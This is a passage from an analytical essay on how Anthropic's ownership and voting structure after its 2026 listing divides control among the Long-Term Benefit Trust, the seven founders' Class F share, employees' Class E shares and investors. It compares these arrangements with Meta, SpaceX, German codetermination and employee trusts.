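In 2023 Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment. To allow for corrections, "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would increase as the Trust gained seats, as the lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance also explained. Anthropic reasoned that by then it would have more experience with the arrangement and less need to adjust it, while more would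 depend on the Trust's decisions.

Critics replied that the failsafe might leave the Trust powerless. Investors who mainly wanted profit might easily assemble a supermajority, especially since Amazon and Google owned large stakes. Anthropic had published neither the required percentages nor the trust agreement, so outsiders could not judge how likely this was.

Part of the answer was in the company's charter, which anyone can obtain from the state of Delaware. ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found two ways to reach the vote needed to change the Trust's position:

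- Holders of half of the Series A preferred shares, the ones sold in an early funding round, and holders of three quarters of the other voting preferred shares could approve the change, subject to a further condition.
- Holders of 85% of all the votes could approve it, not counting the Trust's own.

Neither count included non-voting preferred shares, so an investor could not use them against the Trust, however much it had paid. Under the 85% rule, shareholders with a little over 15% of the votes could protect the Trust by withholding their agreement. The thresholds were high, but ailabwatch found them only slightly reassuring and was unsure whether they were the failsafe Anthropic had described or whether the trust agreement contained another.

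Only the board can propose a charter amendment. Once the Trust elected most of the board, shareholders who wanted to weaken the Trust through the charter would need help from at least one director it had elected. But a clause in the trust agreement could let them do so without the board.

The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. They could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Loops inferred that any power to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. The voting agreement, also unpublished, might have told the Trust how to use its votes. Anthropic had therefore asked the public to trust a safeguard for three years without showing how its shareholders could remove it.

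The November listing changed who could overrule the Trust. The old thresholds referred to preferred shares, which are not among Anthropic's five current share classes. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees vote through Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters and no economic rights.

This addresses the critics' worry about Amazon and Google, which now hold shares with almost no vote. But the power to overrule the trustees has moved to people inside the company, whose work the trustees are meant to oversee. If the Trust's directors paused training and both the founders and the staff objected, they would have a legal remedy, whereas OpenAI's employees had only informal power when they pressed the board to take Altman back in 2023.

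The new rule has advantages. The founders cannot use it alone, so a chief executive who has lost the staff's confidence could not use it to escape the Trust. It also gives Anthropic a remedy if the trustees become incompetent or pursue private aims. Insiders often know more than outside investors about whether a safety objection is sound. Still, founders and employees own much of the company and would lose money together if it fell behind. Requiring a public explanation and a waiting period before they can overrule the Trust would reduce the risk that they act in anger or to protect the value of their shares.

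The founders' and employees' special shares will eventually expire. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The current trustees are therefore also choosing the people who may one day choose the company's most powerful group.

Anthropic has planned for the Class T share to disappear too. It told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a weak replacement for the Trust, because the new holder could elect directors who used their discretion to favour profit.

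The listing documents have answered several of the critics' questions by describing the Trust's seats, confirming that its share has no economic value and identifying who can overrule it. loops had hoped that Anthropic would publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement during the listing. A prospectus summary cannot fully replace these documents, because a single clause on how trustees join or leave could change how independent they are.

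### The trustees and their record

Appointments are almost the only part of the Trust's work that the public can see. The directors it has appointed have mostly been experienced executives, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic has pointed out that Narasimhan oversaw the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant because drug companies routinely hold back products until tests show they are safe enough.

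The Trust's choices also affect which directors examine safety. According to The Standard, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. If loops is correct about Liddell, the Trust chose all three.

The trustees' expertise has changed. The first group included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Kingston quotes the critic Zach Stein-Perlman, who worried that the Trust's two AI safety experts had left and that people from other fields might have replaced them. A later trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has a background in law, governance and international affairs. Anthropic reported that when he joined, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's part in competition between nations.

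After Kreps left the board in May 2026, Kingston counted only three trustees: Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine and Bernanke. The list omits Cuéllar and is two short of the intended five. Kingston thought this group covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but knew less about how people might lose control of AI, though Bernanke had endorsed a book that warns of that danger. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the revised November prospectus, still gives five as the intended number.

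thezvi likewise concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may be enough for part of its job. Trustees judge directors, not models, and people who have run large organisations may be good at recognising a director who asks hard questions. But they also need to know when directors have accepted a poor answer. One or two trustees with technical knowledge, or a small paid staff who report only to the Trust, would help.

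There is no public record of the Trust disagreeing with Anthropic's management or removing a director. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, or they may have settled their objections in private, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

An obvious occasion for disagreement came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The company dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, this was one reason the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Oliver Hart, whose work with Zingales supports letting shareholders vote on ethical questions, signed the statement. The statement criticized the company, not the Trust in particular.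 In February the Trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board, but its trustees could already advise the board, and the public does not know what advice they gave.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. The trustees could help outsiders judge where that point is by publishing a short annual report that lists the advance notices they received, the subjects on which they advised the board and whether the board followed their advice. The report could leave out test results that would help attackers.

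## Giving founders and executives lasting control

Anthropic's trustees depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. Its founders know the models far better, but they also run the company and own a good deal of it. Before the November 2026 listing, Anthropic gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, which all voting shareholders decide together. The founders who control Meta and SpaceX have more power than Anthropic's founders, because neither company has a trust or nonprofit that elects directors.

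### Shares with ten votes each

Founders usually keep control through supervoting shares, which carry many votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote. SpaceX did this when it listed in 2026. Elon Musk had combined it with xAI earlier that year, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls xAI. Under the draft terms in CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, the Class B shares of Musk and a few other insiders carry ten votes each. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* puts Musk's share of the votes at 85%, based on the company's May filing. If SpaceX has only ten-vote and one-vote shares, he must own at least 36% of all shares to have that many votes.

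Mark Zuckerberg had 60.6% of the votes at Meta with 13.4% of the shares on October 1, 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

Meta's need for money could weaken Zuckerberg's control. The company forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Borrowing on that scale can damage its credit rating, and selling voting shares would reduce his majority. In October, Meta therefore announced a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, and planned to give every shareholder one for each share they held. It could then sell more Class C shares to raise money.

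A special committee of Meta's board proposed sunset clauses in return, which would have converted Zuckerberg's supervoting shares into ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. He indicated that he would not support this, or any large share sale that cut his voting control. The committee had little leverage because he can outvote all the other shareholders in board elections.

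The plan would also let him sell much of his stake and keep majority voting control. Half his shares would be Class C, and if he sold them all, he would own 6.7% of the company but still have 60.6% of the votes. A separate agreement lets him sell only a fifth of his Class C shares immediately.

Union pension funds and other shareholders sued to stop the plan, according to *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* (Rutz, 2026). Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before or during a trial due to start on April 19, 2027. That agreement delays a planned $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

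The same Delaware court has already blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare may seek immediate review of the ruling. According to The Legal 500, Cloudflare's founders tried to add this control seven years late. It advises founders to write such control into the charter before selling shares to the public, so that buyers who dislike it can pay less. According to the same commentary, Meta will probably do better in court than Cloudflare because Zuckerberg already holds the votes.

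### One share for seven founders

Anthropic arranged founder control just before its offering, through a plan to issue a single Class F share to Founder LLC, which belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on the company's money. When a company issues new voting shares, ordinary supervoting shares hold a smaller percentage of the votes, but the Class F share's votes increase to keep its percentage the same. The design follows one at the data company Palantir, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

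With this share, the founders can elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. They can also block any merger or charter amendment that needs the approval of shareholders as a whole. The share gives them no vote on releasing a model, but as executives they play a large part in that decision.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the share, and Dario Amodei would need three others to agree with him. Libnanews, which describes the final prospectus, reports that some decisions require more than a majority but does not list them. Each founder also owns Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, and can vote those as they like.

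If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders take part. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes supported a merger proposed by the board, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 and the merger would pass. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but six could.

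This rule gives outside investors real power, but it could weaken the mission. If three of six founders opposed a sale to a careless buyer, the tie would pass the decision to outside investors, whose stake in the sale is mostly financial. A safer rule would count the Class F share against any sale or change of mission that a majority of the founders did not support. Outside investors could still decide ties over ordinary questions.

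Anthropic chose who belongs to the group. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

### When the founders' control ends

Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The limit on selling is loose, because a founder can give away 98% of her shares and keep her say, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

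The Class F right has no expiry date, but it starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that a 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The whole process takes about 18 months. Closing Founder LLC could also end the right.

How long three eligible members might remain is less clear. The Straits Times refers to the founders "or their successors", while Lichtenberg and Libnanews mention only founders. If successors count, the arrangement could outlast the careers of all seven founders, and its effect would depend heavily on who picks the successors.

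Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved the other way this century, towards electing every director each year. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, but they would add little protection while the Trust still elected a majority of the directors, because the buyer could not win those seats. If the Trust's share had also disappeared, the staggered terms might be the main obstacle left.

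### Would founders put the mission first?

Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can accept a year of poor financial results for the sake of safety. Anthropic's filing gives examples of such restraint, including limiting access to Mythos Preview, which has strong cybersecurity abilities, and deciding not to build image and video generators. The second example is weaker, because not building the generators left more computing power for the company's other work. Anthropic made these choices before the Class F share existed, so they are evidence about the founders' judgement but don't show that the founders needed a majority of the votes to exercise it. The same people were in charge when the company dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development.

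The founders could also be sincerely wrong. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A founder who believes this may see a pause as a danger to the mission. Public shareholders cannot vote the founders out even if that belief is mistaken.

Each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, including some options and shares not yet received, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. All have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figure of about 5% for a block of 846.8 million shares. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%,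 among the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

The table applies these stakes to the $2.6 billion that the company gains from immediate release in the delay example.

| Company | Who holds control | Share of votes | Share of the company | Their part of the $2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85% | At least 36%, if there are only two classes | At least $0.9 billion |
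| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | 13.4% | $0.35 billion |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | 50.1% from Class F, plus their Class A votes | About 10% | $0.26 billion, or $37 million each |

Anthropic's founders have the least to gain from a reckless release. After their charity pledge, each would keep only about $7 million of the gain, though a founder who cares about the charities would also value the money that goes to them. On Hansmann's theory, the drawback is that this also weakens their incentive to run the company well.

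Meta shows the risk of control that shareholders cannot challenge. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them. They could not win a vote without Zuckerberg, even if they persuaded nearly every other shareholder. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. If all shares had carried equal votes, shareholders might still have ignored the problem, since the business was very profitable.

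### Unequal votes and sunset clauses

Unequal votes have not obviously hurt investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years as public companies, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points.

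The voting rules may not be the cause of this large gap. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, while founders of weaker ones have to accept what investors offer. Investors may also pay less at the start for shares with little power, which makes later returns look better. The figures measure gains to shareholders, so a company that profited by harming other people would count as a success.

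Three years is also too short to test the main worry about permanent control, which is that such control works less well as a company ages. A founder's knowledge is most valuable when the product is new and outsiders don't yet understand it. Later the technology changes, the founder may lose interest, and she often sells shares while keeping her votes.

A founder who sells shares but keeps most of the votes can gain from projects that hurt the company. For example, a project might cost the company $1 billion but bring her $100 million in personal benefits, such as business for another company she owns. If she held 30% of the shares, her part of the loss would be $300 million, and she should drop the project. If she had sold down to 5%, she would lose only $50 million and come out ahead. The other shareholders couldn't outvote her if she still had most of the votes.

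A sunset clause based on ownership addresses this by ending the special votes when the founder's stake falls below a set level. Anthropic's minimum is too low to solve the problem. If all seven founders gave away 98% of their shares, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still direct 50.1% of the votes. Their pledge to charity makes large gifts likely, although it does not require them to give away that much. Raising the minimum, however, would penalise founders for giving their money away.

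Clauses triggered by events such as death or departure keep control from passing to someone investors never assessed. A fixed time limit is simpler and also covers a founder who stays too long, but for AI developers a limit of about ten years may come too late. thezvi expects the Class F share to last well beyond when Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", the point when AI advances too fast for people to foresee the results. If that is even roughly right, the most dangerous decisions will be made while the founders are still in control, and other checks will have to work during those years.

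A sunset clause also has to specify who gets the founder's power next. In an ordinary company, that power passes to the other shareholders, who may care less about the mission than the founder did. Anthropic handles this better than most companies, because the Trust can keep electing most directors after Class A holders take over the general votes. A company without a mission guardian could let the founder's ordinary powers lapse on schedule and give an independent body a veto over selling the company or changing its mission.

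### How investors have responded

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association whose members include large pension funds, holds that every common share should have one vote. In 2025 it extended this policy to other arrangements with effects similar to those of unequal share classes. CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* argues that these arrangements make insiders less accountable and harm long-term shareholders. The policy does not bind CII's members.

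The Class F share, which has a majority of the votes and no economic rights, is about as far from that policy as a share can be. The Trust's share also conflicts with it, because CII's principle ties power to ownership and makes no exception for a guardian who gives up any financial claim to stay impartial. Investors who want some protection for a mission would need a narrower test, such as whether anyone can remove the people in control if they abandon the mission.

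Anthropic's filing warned that Class A holders generally cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". It also warned that the structure could hinder an unwanted takeover and that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Investors bought the shares anyway, but many probably accepted weak votes in order to own part of a fast-growing company, so their purchases don't show that they approved of the arrangement.

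Proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors on how to vote, have little influence where founders already hold a majority. The Legal 500 predicted that the advisers' first question about Anthropic would be what happens when the founders disagree. Their advice could matter a lot only in that situation, because a Class F share follows the Class A vote when the founders are deadlocked.

### One person or seven

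Control held by one person can pass suddenly to someone else. Because Zuckerberg refused a sunset clause, his votes could pass to people who have never run Meta. At Anthropic, if one founder died or left, six others who know the company would remain, and the transition could not begin until five founders had gone.

A single controller never deadlocks and can act within hours. That helps if he is right to stop a release, but it does harm if his judgment is wrong. Anthropic's founders need four votes, so they can restrain a chief executive who becomes reckless, at least on questions that reach shareholders. However, they may not be fully independent of each other. Two are siblings, and the whole group left OpenAI in 2020 and has stayed together since, so they might make the same mistake for the same reasons.

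Outsiders can at least see whom to blame when one person controls a company. They might not know who was responsible for a decision made by a four-to-three vote inside Founder LLC unless Anthropic published how each founder voted. Publishing the votes would have little downside and would give a founder in the minority some public support.

The rules on leaving are a bigger problem for accountability. A founder who resigned because she thought a release was too dangerous could lose her vote just when her dissent was most useful. Her absence could also turn a four-to-three majority for caution into a tie. Letting a founder who resigns over safety keep her vote for another year would reduce the penalty for speaking up.

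## Giving employees a vote

A founder who resigns from Anthropic over a dangerous release may lose a vote. Most people who build frontier models have no vote except through any shares they own. A company can give its staff formal power by paying them in ordinary shares, issuing a special class of voting shares, letting them elect directors, or holding shares in a trust for them. These four methods give staff a say in different strategic decisions.

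| Method | Release a model or pause training | Replace the chief executive | Sell the company or change its mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | No vote | Indirect, through board elections | A vote on the board's proposal, in proportion to shares held |
| Special voting class | Only if the charter says so | Only if the charter says so | A veto, if the charter grants one |
| Staff-elected directors | A vote, if the question reaches the board | A vote | A vote on whether the board makes the proposal |
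| Trust that holds shares for staff | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Indirect, through the directors it elects | A vote on the board's proposal, decisive if the trust holds enough shares |

### Ordinary shares

AI developers already pay their staff partly in shares. At OpenAI, those shares count towards the two-thirds vote that can remove a director. At Anthropic, employees who own Class A shares have one vote per share, as members of the public do. Those votes matter mainly when the founders cannot form a majority, because otherwise the founders' Class F share decides general shareholder matters.

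Staff usually receive their shares over several years and cannot vote shares they have not yet received. They also have good reason to sell, because their salary and savings depend on the same company. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, to a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Now that the company is listed, an employee who sells a Class A share passes the vote to the buyer. Former employees who keep their shares can go on voting for decades after they leave.

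### Anthropic's Class E

A company can avoid these problems with a special voting class, because it can decide who receives the shares and keep them off the market. Anthropic's Class E is one example. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version before the company set its offering price, Class E is reserved for employees other than the co-founders. Its holders vote on "limited matters", which the cover does not name.

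The most important of these matters seems to be overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the founders cannot do without the employees. Employees could therefore protect a pause in training that the Trust's directors had ordered. But if the founders and the Trust's directors agreed on a reckless release, Class E would apparently give employees no way to stop it.

According to thezvi's reading of the October filing, each employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares they have pledged to charity. An early engineer who pledged 50,000 shares would have about ten times the votes of a colleague who pledged 5,000, and someone who pledged none would have very few or no votes.

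Promising shares to charity reduces an employee's conflict of interest. She won't get richer if the shares rise, so she may judge a pause more impartially. But she may still be tempted to protect the share price for her charities' sake. Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). If an employee gives 10,000 shares with a full match, her charities receive shares worth about $3.3 million at the offering price. A pause that cut the share price by a tenth would cost them about $330,000. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same temptation when they think about their grants.

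The formula also gives most weight to people who joined early and received many shares. A safety researcher hired last month might know more about the newest model than anyone else in the company, yet have almost no say. A designer could give every employee the same basic number of votes and add a limited number for pledges. The founders' pledge is revocable, as the title of Canelakes's article indicates. For employees, only binding pledges should count, because they could otherwise promise shares before a vote and take them back afterwards.

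Early press reports said employees would break ties among the founders. The final prospectus gives that role to Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Employees can therefore help break a tie with any Class A shares they own, but apparently not with Class E shares. The prospectus cover doesn't specify whether Class E could settle some other kind of deadlock, or how large a majority of employees must agree before they and the founders can overrule the Trust.

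Class E expires when the founders' Class F share does, so employees will lose their special vote just as the founders lose control, although employees at that point might be just as able to judge the Trust. The shared expiry makes sense if Class E exists only to restrain the founders. A company that wants its employees to be a lasting check should give their shares a separate expiry date.

### Directors elected by staff

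Staff-elected directors can give employees influence over more decisions than either kind of share, because directors take part in the board's ordinary work. They can also read confidential test results that the company could not safely send to thousands of voters. A Delaware company could give each employee one share of a class that elects one or more directors.

Germany has decades of experience with this idea, which it calls codetermination. Large German companies have two boards. A management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them. The law reserves some seats on the supervisory board for representatives of the staff:

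- In companies with more than 500 employees in Germany, they hold one third of the seats.
- In companies with more than 2,000, they hold half.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. A German company of that size would normally have twelve supervisory board members, six elected by shareholders and six by staff. Of the six elected by staff, two would be trade union representatives and one would be a senior manager.

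Employees with half the seats still have less power than shareholders. The board needs a two-thirds majority to choose its chair, and if it cannot reach one, the shareholders' representatives choose. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and the chair can cast a second vote to break another tie. The six shareholder representatives can therefore win seven to six if they all agree. The employees' side needs to persuade only one of them to win, so its seats matter most when the shareholders' representatives disagree.

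The supervisory board can't take over the company's daily management, but it must list some types of transaction that need its consent. A German AI developer could put the release of its most capable models on that list. Otherwise, staff representatives on the board might learn of a release only after the managers had decided on it, though they would still have a say in whether those managers kept their jobs.

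### What Germany's 1994 reform showed

The obvious objection to staff directors is that they will demand higher pay and deter investors. Economists call the second concern the hold-up problem. Once investors have paid for a factory, workers with power over the company can claim part of its profit as wages, so investors who expect this fund fewer factories.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) tested this objection in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Until 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give staff a third of the supervisory board, with an exception for some family firms. A reform abolished the requirement for corporations that were founded after August 10 of that year and had fewer than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their staff representatives.

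The economists compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the cut-off date. The two groups faced the same economy and were nearly the same age, but the law treated them differently for as long as they stayed small. The economists also checked whether limited liability companies founded before and after the date differed in the same way. The reform did not affect those companies, so a similar gap among them would have suggested another cause.

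Wages were no higher in companies with staff representatives, and workers did not receive a larger share of their company's gains. Investment did not fall. If anything, these companies built up more capital, the opposite of what the hold-up theory predicts. Staff representatives had no clear effect on profits or the cost of borrowing.

This may be because representatives who see the company's accounts can reassure their colleagues that an investment is worthwhile, or because a third of the votes is too few to extract anything. Either way, the result is mildly encouraging for a frontier AI developer that must keep raising money, because a minority of staff directors seems unlikely to ruin the business. It also suggests that the costs Hansmann expects from mixing owners with different interests can be small when one group keeps a clear majority.

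But the study provides almost no evidence about safety decisions, because it measured pay, investment and financial results, not harm to people outside the company. The firms affected by the reform were small, and their workers earned wages and rarely held fortunes in company shares. Because staff representatives held only a third of the seats, a united majority could usually have outvoted any who wanted to delay a dangerous product.

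Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Staff representatives held half the seats on the carmaker's supervisory board in 2015, when the company admitted installing software in about 11 million diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The representatives may not have known about the software, in which case being on the board had not been enough to get them the information they needed. If someone had told them, they would have had to weigh the health of strangers against the jobs of the people who elected them.

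### A trust that holds shares for staff

A company can also place its shares in a trust for the benefit of all its employees. The best-known example is the John Lewis Partnership, which runs British department stores and the supermarket chain Waitrose. Its founder, John Spedan Lewis, transferred the business to a trust in two stages, in 1929 and 1950. Employees do not own individual shares that they can sell. When the company pays a bonus, each employee receives the same percentage of salary.

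The partners elect a council, which chooses some of the company's directors and can dismiss the chair. In May 2023, after a year of heavy losses, the council voted against the chair, Sharon White, on the company's recent performance but supported her plans for its future. She stayed, and later announced she would not seek a second term. Employees could therefore formally criticise the chair without threatening to resign together. OpenAI's staff had no such procedure in November 2023, when almost all of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

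This kind of trust protects a company well from takeover, because employees have no shares of their own to sell to a bidder. It also keeps votes with the current staff, since people who leave take no shares with them. But its purpose is employees' welfare. John Lewis's constitution long named the happiness of its members as the ultimate aim, and a trustee who followed a similar rule at an AI developer might oppose a pause that threatened jobs. A developer with a mission would have to write the mission into the trust's purpose and specify which aim came first.

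Raising capital is the bigger obstacle. If a trust owns all the ordinary shares, the company can't sell new ones to investors without diluting the trust. In 2023 John Lewis considered raising money from outside investors, but later dropped the idea. Anthropic would find it much harder to do without them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. A developer could give the trust a small stake with extra votes, but that would be closer to a special voting class than to full ownership by a trust.

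American companies often use a looser version, the employee stock ownership plan. A trustee holds the shares and credits them to employees' accounts. In an unlisted company, the trustee normally votes the shares, but employees can direct the vote on a few major questions, including a merger or the sale of nearly all the assets. So employees of an unlisted developer might have a say over its sale but not over who sits on its board. In a listed company, employees direct the votes of the shares in their accounts on every question.

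Employees can split into opposing groups, as they did under the ownership plan at United Airlines. In 1994 staff accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the company and three of the twelve board seats. The pilots and machinists took part, but the flight attendants did not. Disputes over pay continued, and the airline filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, after the September 11 attacks had badly hurt the industry. An AI developer's researchers, engineers and sales staff could disagree just as strongly about a release, although they have higher pay and more shares.

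### Would employees protect the mission?

Employees are often the first to see that something is wrong. For example, the engineer who runs a safety test knows whether a manager shortened it, but a trustee who reads the summary may not. Employees can also quit, which gives their objections some force.

Employees differ in how much they know about a model's dangers. Someone who sells subscriptions may know little more than a well-informed customer. If all 5,300 employees voted on whether to release a model, the result would mix a few expert opinions with many less informed ones. It makes more sense for staff to elect a director who can question the experts, or to vote on lasting rules such as the Trust's powers.

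Employees' financial stake in the company is a more serious problem. At the offering price and the share count implied by Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. In the delay example, an employee with $10 million of those shares would get only about $19,000 of the $2.6 billion gain from immediate release, which is unlikely to change her mind. But if a long pause let a rival overtake Anthropic and halved the share price, she would lose $5 million. Employees may therefore judge a short delay well but a long one poorly.

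Share ownership can also encourage caution. A pension fund with small stakes in many companies can survive the collapse of one developer, but an employee could lose her job and most of her savings at once. She therefore has a personal reason to fear an accident that would destroy the company. Her shares don't give her the same reason to fear harm that the company would never have to pay for.

Growth may weaken the staff's attachment to the mission. Anthropic had just over 800 employees when it made its 2025 offer to buy back shares, according to The Decoder, so more than four fifths of its current staff joined later. People who chose a small company with an unusual emphasis on safety may care more about its mission than those who joined one of the most valuable companies in the world. But recent recruits missed most of the rise in the share price, so they usually have less money at stake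 and might find it easier to vote for a pause, even if they are less devoted to the mission.

There is little public evidence of how developers' staff would vote. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Nearly all agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. On average, respondents who worked at developers agreed more with the proposed safety practices than the others did. This suggests that such employees support safeguards in principle. But the survey sampled leading experts, not typical staff, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

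People's behaviour is better evidence, although their motives can be hard to judge. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back former employees' shares. Kokotajlo's choice shows that some people will put the mission ahead of a lot of money. The motives of the much larger number of employees who supported Altman in November 2023 are less clear.

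A public letter is a poor guide to how people would vote in private, because colleagues can see who has and hasn't signed. Any formal employee vote should therefore use a secret ballot run by someone outside the company. Managers should not be able to find out how an individual voted, or whether she voted.

### Speaking without a vote

Employees without formal power sometimes change a company's decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles. Executives could do this without employees' consent, which a class veto in the charter would have required.

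In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and for protection from retaliation if they went public. These rights would complement a vote, because a director elected by staff can act only on problems she hears about, and employees may not tell her if they fear losing their jobs or shares.

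Signatories of the 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* could also put public pressure on executives, but such a letter does not oblige a board to vote on anything or even to reply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the same subject in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to thezvi's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own but will adopt other measures to pace development only if the whole industry does. Employees who want Anthropic to slow down alone can argue for it, but their Class E shares do not appear to let them put the question to a vote.

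## Rights for outside investors and business partners

Anthropic's employees have a share class to vote with, but its largest suppliers have almost no vote, even though two of them, Amazon and Google, together own 28% of the company. These suppliers rely on contracts instead, as Microsoft largely does at OpenAI. A contract can affect a strategic decision as much as a vote can, because it can determine whether the company can afford to carry it out.

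### What investors in a private company usually get

A venture capital fund can't easily sell its stake in a start-up if it dislikes how the founders run the company. It therefore negotiates control rights before it invests, and usually gets them by buying preferred shares. The main investor in a funding round can often choose a director. Larger investors also receive regular accounts and budgets.

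Protective provisions also give preferred shareholders a veto over some decisions. A typical charter requires their consent before the company merges, dissolves, creates shares that rank ahead of theirs, or changes the charter to their disadvantage. Many charters also require consent for large loans. Consent may require a simple majority of the preferred shares or a higher share, such as 60%. Under some charters, any of these actions taken without the required consent is void from the start.

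A merger can replace a class of shares with something worse without a separate charter amendment, and Delaware courts have held that a veto over amendments alone may not cover such a merger. Lawyers therefore word the veto to cover changes made through a merger as well. A mission guardian's veto needs the same wording, or a board might remove the guardian's rights by merging the company into a new one.

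Investors also bargain over how the company can be sold. Under a common term called a drag-along clause, every shareholder must sell if the board and a set majority of shareholders accept an offer. This prevents a small shareholder from delaying the deal to get a higher price. But it could also force a mission guardian to sell its shares to a careless buyer, so a developer should exempt the guardian from the clause.

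Most of these rights end when a company goes public, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones. Anthropic's preferred shareholders lost their one board seat this way.

### What the public bought

Public investors bought Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. According to Financial Express, these shares together have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders' Class F share has the rest, which is enough to block a merger proposed by the board, or to approve it even if every Class A holder voted no.

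Delaware law requires the separate consent of Class A holders for only a few changes to the charter:

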